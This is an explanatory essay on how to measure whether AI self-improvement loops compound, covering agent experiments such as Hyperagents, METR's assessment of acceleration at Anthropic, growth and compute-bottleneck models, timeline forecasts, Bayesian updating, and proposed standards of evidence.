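How much a score rises each round depends on both the agent's skill and the difficulty of the improvements that remain, so the curve alone can't show whether the gains compound. An agent that never changes can raise the score of a training program for a hundred rounds by adding one small improvement to another. A flattening curve isn't evidence against compounding either, because the easy improvements tend to come first, and a later agent may have to be much better just to keep the score rising.

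To separate the two, experimenters can save the agent at several points in the loop and measure how much each version improves the same target, which none of them has worked on, using the same budget and language model. They should also stop each version from rewriting itself during the test, since its successors would otherwise make some of the improvements. The target needs plenty of room for improvement, because two versions that both reach the maximum score will look equally good.

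Suppose experimenters test five generations of the puzzle agent in this way, starting each from a scaffold that solves 40 of 100 puzzles. The table gives the average gain in puzzles solved for two invented cases.

| Generation of the agent | Compounding | Flattening |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Second | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Third | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Fourth | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| Fifth | 19.5 | 11.8 |

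In the compounding case, each generation's gain is 25 per cent larger than the previous one. In the flattening case, gains also grow, but by half as much each time, so no generation gains more than 12 puzzles. Both loops are recursive, because later agents are better at making improvements, but only the compounding loop keeps accelerating.

Experimenters cannot distinguish these cases with two generations, and can barely do so with three. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 puzzles, it takes about 84 runs of each of the first three generations to tell whether the increases are growing or shrinking, with the usual 80 per cent power. With five generations, experimenters can compare the first increase with the last, and need only about ten runs of each generation involved. A long series with a few repeats is therefore more informative than a short one with many.

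### Experiments that compared improvers

The published experiments closest to this test cover two generations. AIDE²'s ignition test found almost no difference between the evolved AIDE₄₇ and Weco's human-built agent as improvers, but it had few runs and did not include AIDE₀, the agent that AIDE₄₇ evolved from. AIDE₄₇ could be a far better improver than AIDE₀ and still only equal an agent that engineers had refined for two years. A ceiling on the grades may also have hidden a difference, because both improvers finished very close to the best grade of the main run, which was twice as long.

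*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same lead author, provides the clearest test so far. Agents in the earlier system could not change the procedure that chose what to improve next, and they got better at making improvements only insofar as practice at coding made them better at editing agents. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. It can therefore change how it makes improvements, although people still fix the rules for choosing parent agents and for scoring.

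The team measures the skill of a meta agent with "improvement@k". The meta agent, which stays fixed during the test, gets k attempts to produce better task agents, and the attempt with the best validation score counts:

imp@k = test score of the chosen task agent − test score of the starting task agent.

Zhang and colleagues first ran the loop five times, for 100 iterations each, on two jobs at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. They took one hyperagent from each run, favouring those whose descendants had improved the most. They then tested on a third job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and each meta agent had 50 attempts. They also mixed old and new parts, completing a two-by-two design.

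| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median imp@50 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came with the evolved meta agent. The result is unlikely to be luck, despite the small number of runs. The team resampled five runs to get an interval for the median, and an interval made this way normally stretches from the lowest run to the highest. All five evolved meta agents therefore seem to have beaten all five original ones. If the two kinds were equally good, that would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

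It is less clear what the evolved meta agents had become better at. The starting task agent scored zero on mathematics grading because its answers were not in the required format, so the zero is weak evidence of how well the underlying language model can grade. Much of the 0.62 may come from repairing the format and letting the model use an ability it already had. The second row of the table fits this explanation. The original meta agent usually made almost no progress, but it reached about 0.56 in at least one run, as it might if a single repair produced most of the gain. The evolved meta agents had written tools to track scores and keep notes between attempts, which would help with such a repair and with many other tasks. They were clearly better at getting a broken agent to work, but the experiment doesn't show how much better they would be at improving one that already works.

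A longer experiment gives less support for compounding. The team ran the full loop for 200 iterations on mathematics grading, starting from either the evolved hyperagents or the original one, and let both rewrite themselves. Runs that started from the evolved hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for the original, a difference that was not statistically significant. If gains compounded strongly, the evolved hyperagents' lead should have grown over time, yet it had almost disappeared. However, the human-designed grader ProofAutoGrader scores 0.670 on the same test, so there may have been little room left for a lead.

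An evolved meta agent also improved ProofAutoGrader, raising its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. Running the original and evolved meta agents several times each from this strong starting point would be a much better test than starting from a score of zero. On coding, where the older Darwin Gödel Machine already worked well, making the improvement procedure editable brought no visible advantage. The hyperagents reached 34 per cent on the Polyglot subset, compared with 38 per cent for the older system.

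Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The results are good evidence for a weaker claim, that a loop can produce a better improver than the one it started with and that the skill can carry over to a different kind of task. Their measurements correspond to the first generation and one later generation in the invented series.

All of these experiments keep the language model's weights fixed, which may limit how far an improver can develop. Training the model over several cycles removes that limit, but it hasn't produced longer series of results. MASS, a multi-cycle training project from October 2026, covers two cycles, and the two resulting gains are too few to show whether gains compound or flatten.

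### Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies use each model to help build the next, so they run the self-improvement loop at full scale. But nobody can repeat a company's year without the AI, so measurements taken at these companies have no control.

The most detailed assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

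METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

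The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Understated early figures would make Anthropic's later growth look faster than it was.

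The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The distinction between a jump and a lasting change of pace matters because one good idea could explain a jump, but only an ongoing cause could sustain the change.

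METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. A new kind of training, for example, can speed up progress whether or not AI systems helped to invent it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models.

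Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to put it together. The guess comes from people who saw the data and had no financial stake in the answer, so it is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but much weaker than a published measurement.

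Anthropic's own statements give a similar figure. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version of that document to calculate a 1.97-fold speedup from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Whether the speedup has reached twofold matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which attaches consequences to a doubling, but these estimates of the pace of research are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

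OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about how fast its models improve. OpenAI reported in its September post that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. These figures measure effort but not how much it achieved.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, comes closer to measuring results. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. People chose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may have changed over that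 period. The rise overstates the agents' progress if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, and understates it if they began handing over harder ones. A doubling in seven months is still substantial, and it shows that newer agents give more help, but not how much faster the next model arrived as a result.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement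 a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. If progress gets harder every year, AI could supply a large part of the gains while the overall rate stays the same. Something may also have changed within a few weeks. But the October report is based on a measured trend and the interview on one executive's judgement, so the report should count for more. It needs the same caution as METR's result, because Google DeepMind chose the index and because a trend can look steady despite an acceleration as small as 1.1, the low end of METR's range. The report also shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the speed of progress.

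### Has public discovery sped up?

If AI were making research much more productive everywhere, public records of discoveries should show it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) plots every such series METR could find and looks for a change of slope around January 2026.

Discoveries of software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Progress in mathematics probably accelerated too, though it is harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of those lists, was solved in November.

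Optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI research. METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven optimisation series, which included the NanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of a commercial solver for planning problems. AI had contributed to two of the seven. METR calls the lack of clear acceleration something of a puzzle, given how many AI-driven optimisations companies and universities have announced.

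One of the seven series, which tracks the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since changed completely. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowers it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as the previous six combined. A second paper in November proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The result applies to extremely large matrices and does not by itself make AI training cheaper, but it shows that a finding of "no acceleration" can quickly become outdated.

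The other six series are weak evidence against a strong feedback loop in public research. Some of them have new records only a few times a year, so a real change of pace could take a long time to appear. Agents also collected the data, which METR warns probably still contain mistakes. The series are even weaker evidence about research inside companies, which have good reason to keep a more efficient training method secret. People may also have spent far more on using AI to search for vulnerabilities than for better algorithms.

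### Why a faster pace may not sustain itself

If Anthropic's progress really has doubled and AI caused most of the change, that could be either the early stage of a self-sustaining loop or a large one-time boost to research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how large the boost to researchers must be. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double, or 2.5 times as fast if software used to supply two thirds.

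Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in which case software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the required software speed-up at two to three times, which would need four to nine times as much labour. She raises the labour estimate to perhaps ten times because months of faster progress have already used up some easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

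That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the assumptions allow a wide range of answers and people estimated their own speed-up rather than measuring it. Another calculation, by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes*, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone plausibly make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a much weaker claim than a tenfold gain.

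Cotra writes in the essay's subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Acceleration compounds only if AI's helpfulness to research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Suppose each step in capability takes 20 per cent more research than the one before. An AI that makes research ten times as productive brings the next step much sooner, but if it never gets more helpful, each later step still takes 20 per cent longer than the last. Each step must make the AI 20 per cent more helpful to keep the new pace, and more than that to keep accelerating. Growth models represent this balance with the parameter r. A single doubling of the pace isn't enough to determine r, because it shows how much AI helps now but not how much help each further step will add.

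The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, according to the company's November post. Some of the extra help therefore comes from buying more AI. A loop that speeds up only while spending grows is not sustaining itself, and it would slow down once the company could no longer increase its budget as quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

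METR's estimate also compares only two periods, before and after October 2025, so it has the same limitation as the two-generation experiments. A third period would be much more informative, provided compute and staff grow as they did before. If Anthropic's models still improve at about twice the old rate in the year to October 2027, AI's help will have grown just enough to offset the rising difficulty. If the rate falls back towards the old one, difficulty will have grown faster than AI's help. If it rises to three or four times the old rate, that will be the first good evidence of compounding at full scale.

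## How far should one result move a forecast?

Forecasts of self-accelerating AI research depend on a few quantities, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A result should move a forecast only as far as it provides evidence about those quantities, and most small agent experiments measure none of them directly.

### The growth model behind the forecasts

Most of these forecasts start from a model that economists built for ordinary technology. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same level of capability. Let R be the research input, meaning the amount of work that goes into finding better algorithms. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

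R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research increases. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research only doubles the rate of progress, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given amount of research can produce.

While people do the research, research input R grows only as companies add people and equipment. For efficiency A to grow at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is the feedback parameter r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

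Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency in running models improves along with efficiency in training them, doubling A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and replacing R with A in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to

A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is larger than β), and more time if r is below 1. The table shows three cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 days.

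| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 days | 135 | 181 | 244 |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.4 | 100 days | 82 | 67 | 55 |

Past data do not settle which case applies. Researchers at Epoch AI used the number of publishing authors as a stand-in for research input and estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints.

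AI does only part of the research today, so whether acceleration sustains itself also depends on how much each gain in capability raises research productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rough estimate of how large that effect must be. Efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year, which puts r near 1. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period in which the index rose 16 points, or about 9 per cent per point. The economists think even this is an overestimate, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

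Small changes to the inputs would reverse that conclusion. If r were 2.4, the top of the range for image recognition, the threshold would fall to about 6 per cent per point. The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine, the recent figure would be about 15 per cent, at the original threshold. METR's researchers are least sure about this link from better models to faster research.

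Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee lasting acceleration. The economists describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work. If a company's GPU kernels already run at half the hardware's limit, perfect kernels would run twice as fast, but no further speedup would be possible. Many of the gains in the agent experiments have a similar limit.

### The compute bottleneck

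The derivation above treats research as if it needed only labour. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers who share the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists express this objection with a formula that combines labour L and experimental compute K:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ describes how well labour and compute can replace each other. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits research output, however much there is of the other. The table shows how much research output rises as labour grows, with compute held at its starting level.

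| ρ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.15 | 2.9 times | 6.8 times | about 100 times |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |

In the first row, automating all the labour at most doubles the pace, so a software-driven explosion is impossible. The maximum speed-up in the second row is so large that other limits may matter sooner.

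In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how replaceable compute is. They fitted two versions of the formula, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether researchers need more experimental compute as frontier training runs get larger.

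People who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so K also rises with A. This reply works as long as experiments on models of a fixed capability remain informative. It fails if researchers have to test ideas at the full size of a frontier run, because such a run uses the same chips for the same time however efficient the algorithm is. Evidence on whether small-scale results carry over therefore shows how much a particular discovery is worth and also helps show whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop.

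### Timeline models and their inputs

Timeline models assign values to these quantities and calculate dates from them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters. It uses the growth equation above, with research split between labour and compute (ρ = 0), and adds an equation for f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032, although the model assumes AI never automates everything.

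Kwa's date depends far more on β and on how quickly automation rises with capability than on the other inputs. In Kwa's range, going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, that increase would take about 7 to 20 months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model with 33 parameters. Kwa points out that one of them could move the forecast arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The three forecasters used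 the same model but chose their own inputs, and their median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

Neither model has an input for the score of a self-improving agent on a benchmark. The table shows what a small experiment could contribute.

| Input | What a small experiment can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | How fast an agent's discoveries dry up on one task | Whether new lines of research open as old ones close |
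| How well labour replaces compute | How much agents gain from more thinking or more GPU time | Whether the trade-off is the same for frontier-size runs |
| How quickly automation rises with capability | How much better each new model does in the same scaffold | How much of a company's research resembles the task |
| How much of the research AI does now | Almost nothing | Nearly everything; this needs trials and records inside companies |

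*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a direct test of the second input, in which companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive with people, so the economists suggest using AI agents instead. A university could run a small version of the experiment.

The main agent experiments were not designed to estimate any of these inputs. They also leave out a step that companies cannot avoid, which is carrying gains through evaluation, training and deployment into the next system. In Burtsev's model, the strength of the feedback depends on the fraction of potential gains that get through this step. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, that fraction is close to one by design, because the next agent runs on whichever version scored best.

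A measurement from inside a company can move these models much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI now makes the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term means that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2028. The forecasters name METR's assessment as the biggest of many influences on the change.

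Keeping only the simulated futures that match the measurement moved the model's median date to February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later. The result is sensitive to how precise one assumes the measurement to be. If Anthropic's overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, which would hardly have been news. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had already estimated a speed-up of about 1.2 soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and he reports that the AI Futures team held a similar view of researchers' productivity.

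### Updating by likelihood ratios

Most results do not fit easily into a timeline model, but a forecaster can still estimate how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this likelihood ratio gives the updated odds.

This example uses invented figures to show the method. A forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance to the hypothesis that AI research will enter a self-sustaining acceleration within five years has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A result that is 1.3 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises the odds to 0.325, a probability of about 25 per cent. A result four times as likely raises the odds to 1, or 50 per cent.

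A published gain on a small task usually has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people on both sides expected it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot picking apples. Even a robot that can reach only the low branches fills the first baskets quickly. A burst of early gains is therefore likely whether or not the agent can ever make the harder improvements.

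Selective publication weakens the evidence further. Suppose 40 teams each build an improvement loop, and only successful teams publish. Each team has a 20 per cent chance of success if the hypothesis is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. A success by a team the forecaster had picked in advance would have a likelihood ratio of 2. But the chance that at least one of the 40 succeeds is more than 98 per cent whether or not the hypothesis is true, so news that some team has succeeded has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01.

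The forecaster still needs to know how many teams failed. Learning that eight of the 40 independent teams had succeeded would raise the odds almost sixfold, while learning that only four had would cut them to less than a quarter of their earlier value.

Selection affects negative results too, as the choice of hard tasks for RSI Bench shows. A forecaster who discounts a success because someone selected it should discount the low scores on that benchmark for the same reason.

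#### Doubt at each step of the claim ladder

Suppose a result would have a ratio of 4 if it showed gains that compound at frontier scale. A reader is 80 per cent sure that the gain is real. If it is real, the reader is 80 per cent sure that the agent caused it and, given each earlier step, equally sure that the gain is general, that it transfers and that it compounds. Multiplying the five probabilities gives a 33 per cent chance that the whole claim is true.

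The forecast should be 50 per cent if the claim is true. If it is false, the forecast should fall a little, to perhaps 14 per cent, because compounding gains would have been more likely if acceleration were close. The weighted average is 26 per cent, not much above the original 20. Even 80 per cent is generous for the upper steps. Most experiments did not test transfer to frontier scale or compounding, so they are no reason for more confidence in either.

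#### Ten papers are not ten results

Small updates can add up. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would multiply the odds by almost 14 and raise the forecast from 20 per cent to 78. But if all ten reflect the same underlying fact, they count as one result and should raise the forecast only to about 25 per cent.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and SWE-bench Verified, and both gained partly from better file-editing tools. The second result confirms that this model could fix weaknesses in those tools, but provides little evidence about other models or other weaknesses.

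A standard formula gives a rough size for the overlap. If the errors in n results have an average correlation of c, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent results. With ten results and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. The combined ratio is then about 1.6, and the forecast rises to 29 per cent. An eleventh paper on the same benchmark adds almost nothing, while a first paper with a different model on a different kind of research could add more than the previous nine did. Failures overlap as well. If one family of models tends to give up early, it will do badly on several benchmarks for the same reason.

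### Reasons to move further

Someone who follows these rules will barely react to any single paper. There are good arguments that this is too cautious.

A single success proves that something is possible. Before the Hyperagents experiment, a forecaster could reasonably have doubted that a loop would produce a better improver than the one it started with. How far the result should move the forecast depends on how strong that doubt was. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that such loops can work, so once they are shown to work, the forecaster should divide the probability of acceleration by the probability they had given to such loops being possible. A forecaster who started with a 20 per cent chance of acceleration should move to 40 per cent if they had thought such loops had a 50 per cent chance of being possible, but only to 21 per cent if they had been 95 per cent sure. Most people who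 build timeline models were already that confident, because they assume that AI can contribute to AI research and disagree about how much. A single success doesn't show how often the loop works or what it costs.

A better argument is that the trend from one generation of models to the next matters more than the level any of them has reached. Kokotajlo's estimates in August, taken from Lifland and colleagues, show why. He thought that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to fully automated coding. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and leads to May 2028. That date would be five months later if the true speed-up in August was only 1.5, and more than eight months later if the gain doubles every seven months instead of five.

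Trends also cancel some kinds of error. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the doubling time is still correct if they always report twice the true gain, and too short only if they exaggerate more as the models become more impressive.

This is a strong reason to rerun the same small experiment with each new model, keeping the scaffold, budget and tasks unchanged. It doesn't add much weight to the existing papers, most of which report the level that one model reached. Telling a trend from a jump also takes several model generations. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared to bring six months of progress in about two, Todd thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run, and wanted to see whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend.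 His caution was reasonable. It took about half a year, until November, to learn from Anthropic's later models that the faster pace had probably lasted.

The third argument is that, because of that delay, anyone who waits for clean evidence may learn too late. The earlier table of doubling times shows how little a self-amplifying process might stand out at first. If r is 1.4, the first two doublings take 182 days, compared with 200 days if r is 1, and no current measurement could reliably detect that difference. After four doublings the gap is 96 days, which is much easier to see. But if r stayed at 1.4, the doublings would keep getting shorter and the formula would reach infinity after about 557 days, more than half of which would already have passed. In reality r would fall as software approached physical limits, but possibly only after enormous progress.

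The possibility of learning about acceleration too late does not make acceleration more likely. A forecaster who raises the probability from 25 to 50 per cent because a mistake would be harmful has confused how likely acceleration is with how harmful a mistake would be. Anyone who then uses that forecast to choose precautions will count the harm twice.

### What to believe and what to do

The stakes belong in the decision about precautions. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if the acceleration came. It is worth taking whenever the probability is above 5 per cent. At 20 per cent the case for it is already strong, and no small experiment could plausibly change that. A precaution that costs 8 units and prevents the same harm is worth taking only above 40 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, a result with a likelihood ratio of 4 would justify this precaution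 by raising the probability to 50 per cent, but a ratio of 1.3 would raise it only to about 25 per cent.

Monitoring, better security and repeated measurement are closer to the first kind of precaution, and a long halt to frontier training is closer to the second. Lifland and colleagues argue for pausing or substantially slowing frontier development, ideally across the whole industry. Their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 supports that more easily than a forecast like Kwa's does, but someone who thinks the harm would be large enough could support a pause at a much lower probability.

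In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, even though they might have crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning has to come before the risk is high to be useful.

Anthropic's policy has a similar design. According to Cotra, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires it to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration need only be "plausibly attributable" to AI. A rule like this will sometimes trigger when nothing dangerous is happening. If a company takes a precaution each time the probability of harm reaches 25 per cent, the harm will be absent about three times in four, but the company should still take the precaution the next time if the burden is small compared with the harm.

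## What should an experiment show before it counts as evidence of self-improvement?

The nine standards proposed here set a minimum test for each claim on the claim ladder. Some come from existing rules for machine learning research, and the rest address problems specific to improvement loops. All nine apply equally to experiments that find no improvement.

### Rules that already exist

The REFORMS checklist, which 19 researchers published in 2024, has 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning, including whether test data leaked into training, whether the baselines were suitable, how uncertain the results are and whether they would hold elsewhere. Evan Miller's 2024 paper on error bars for language model tests treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger pool, recommends comparing models on the same questions, and explains how to work out how many questions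 a comparison needs.

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is used to check whether agents need the intended skill to succeed at a benchmark's tasks and whether the evaluator recognises success correctly. Ding and colleagues report that applying the checklist exposed faulty judgements of success in seven of ten benchmarks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka add that flaws in tasks or scoring can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100 per cent in relative terms, so an agent that solves 20 per cent of the tasks might appear to solve 40 per cent.

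Preregistration means fixing the hypothesis, the measurements and the decision rule before collecting data. Before they reran the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, Ding and colleagues committed their protocol, code and inputs to a repository, along with a prediction that the main results would not change. A team that preregisters can't choose its main comparison after seeing the results.

These rules mostly assume that the system being tested stays fixed. An improvement loop changes the system during the experiment, and the claim may be about how good each version is at producing the next.

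### A minimum test for each claim

| Claim | Minimum test | Existing rules it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is real | Run the whole loop at least four times for each method compared, and give an interval for the difference. Test the final version again with fresh seeds on unseen tasks. | Miller on error bars; REFORMS on leakage and uncertainty |
| The agent caused it | Give a tuned baseline the same budget, and test the main components in a factorial ablation. | REFORMS on baselines; Miller on paired comparisons |
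| The gain is general | Add a kind of task that played no part in the loop, and have an outside team repeat the experiment. | REFORMS on reproducibility and generality |
| The gain transfers to frontier scale | Repeat the comparison on every held-out test with at least three sizes of model. | None directly |
| The gains compound | Compare the first generation and at least two later ones as improvers, with equal budgets. | Preregistration, to fix the expected pattern in advance |

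For every claim, the evaluator must also be outside the agent's reach, in line with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and the team must log every trial with its cost.

The minimum is four runs per method because, if two methods are equally good, the chance that all four runs of one beat all four runs of the other is 2 in 70, or about 3 per cent. With three runs each, the chance is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent, so even a perfect separation would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold. Smaller gains need more runs, according to the sample-size rule.

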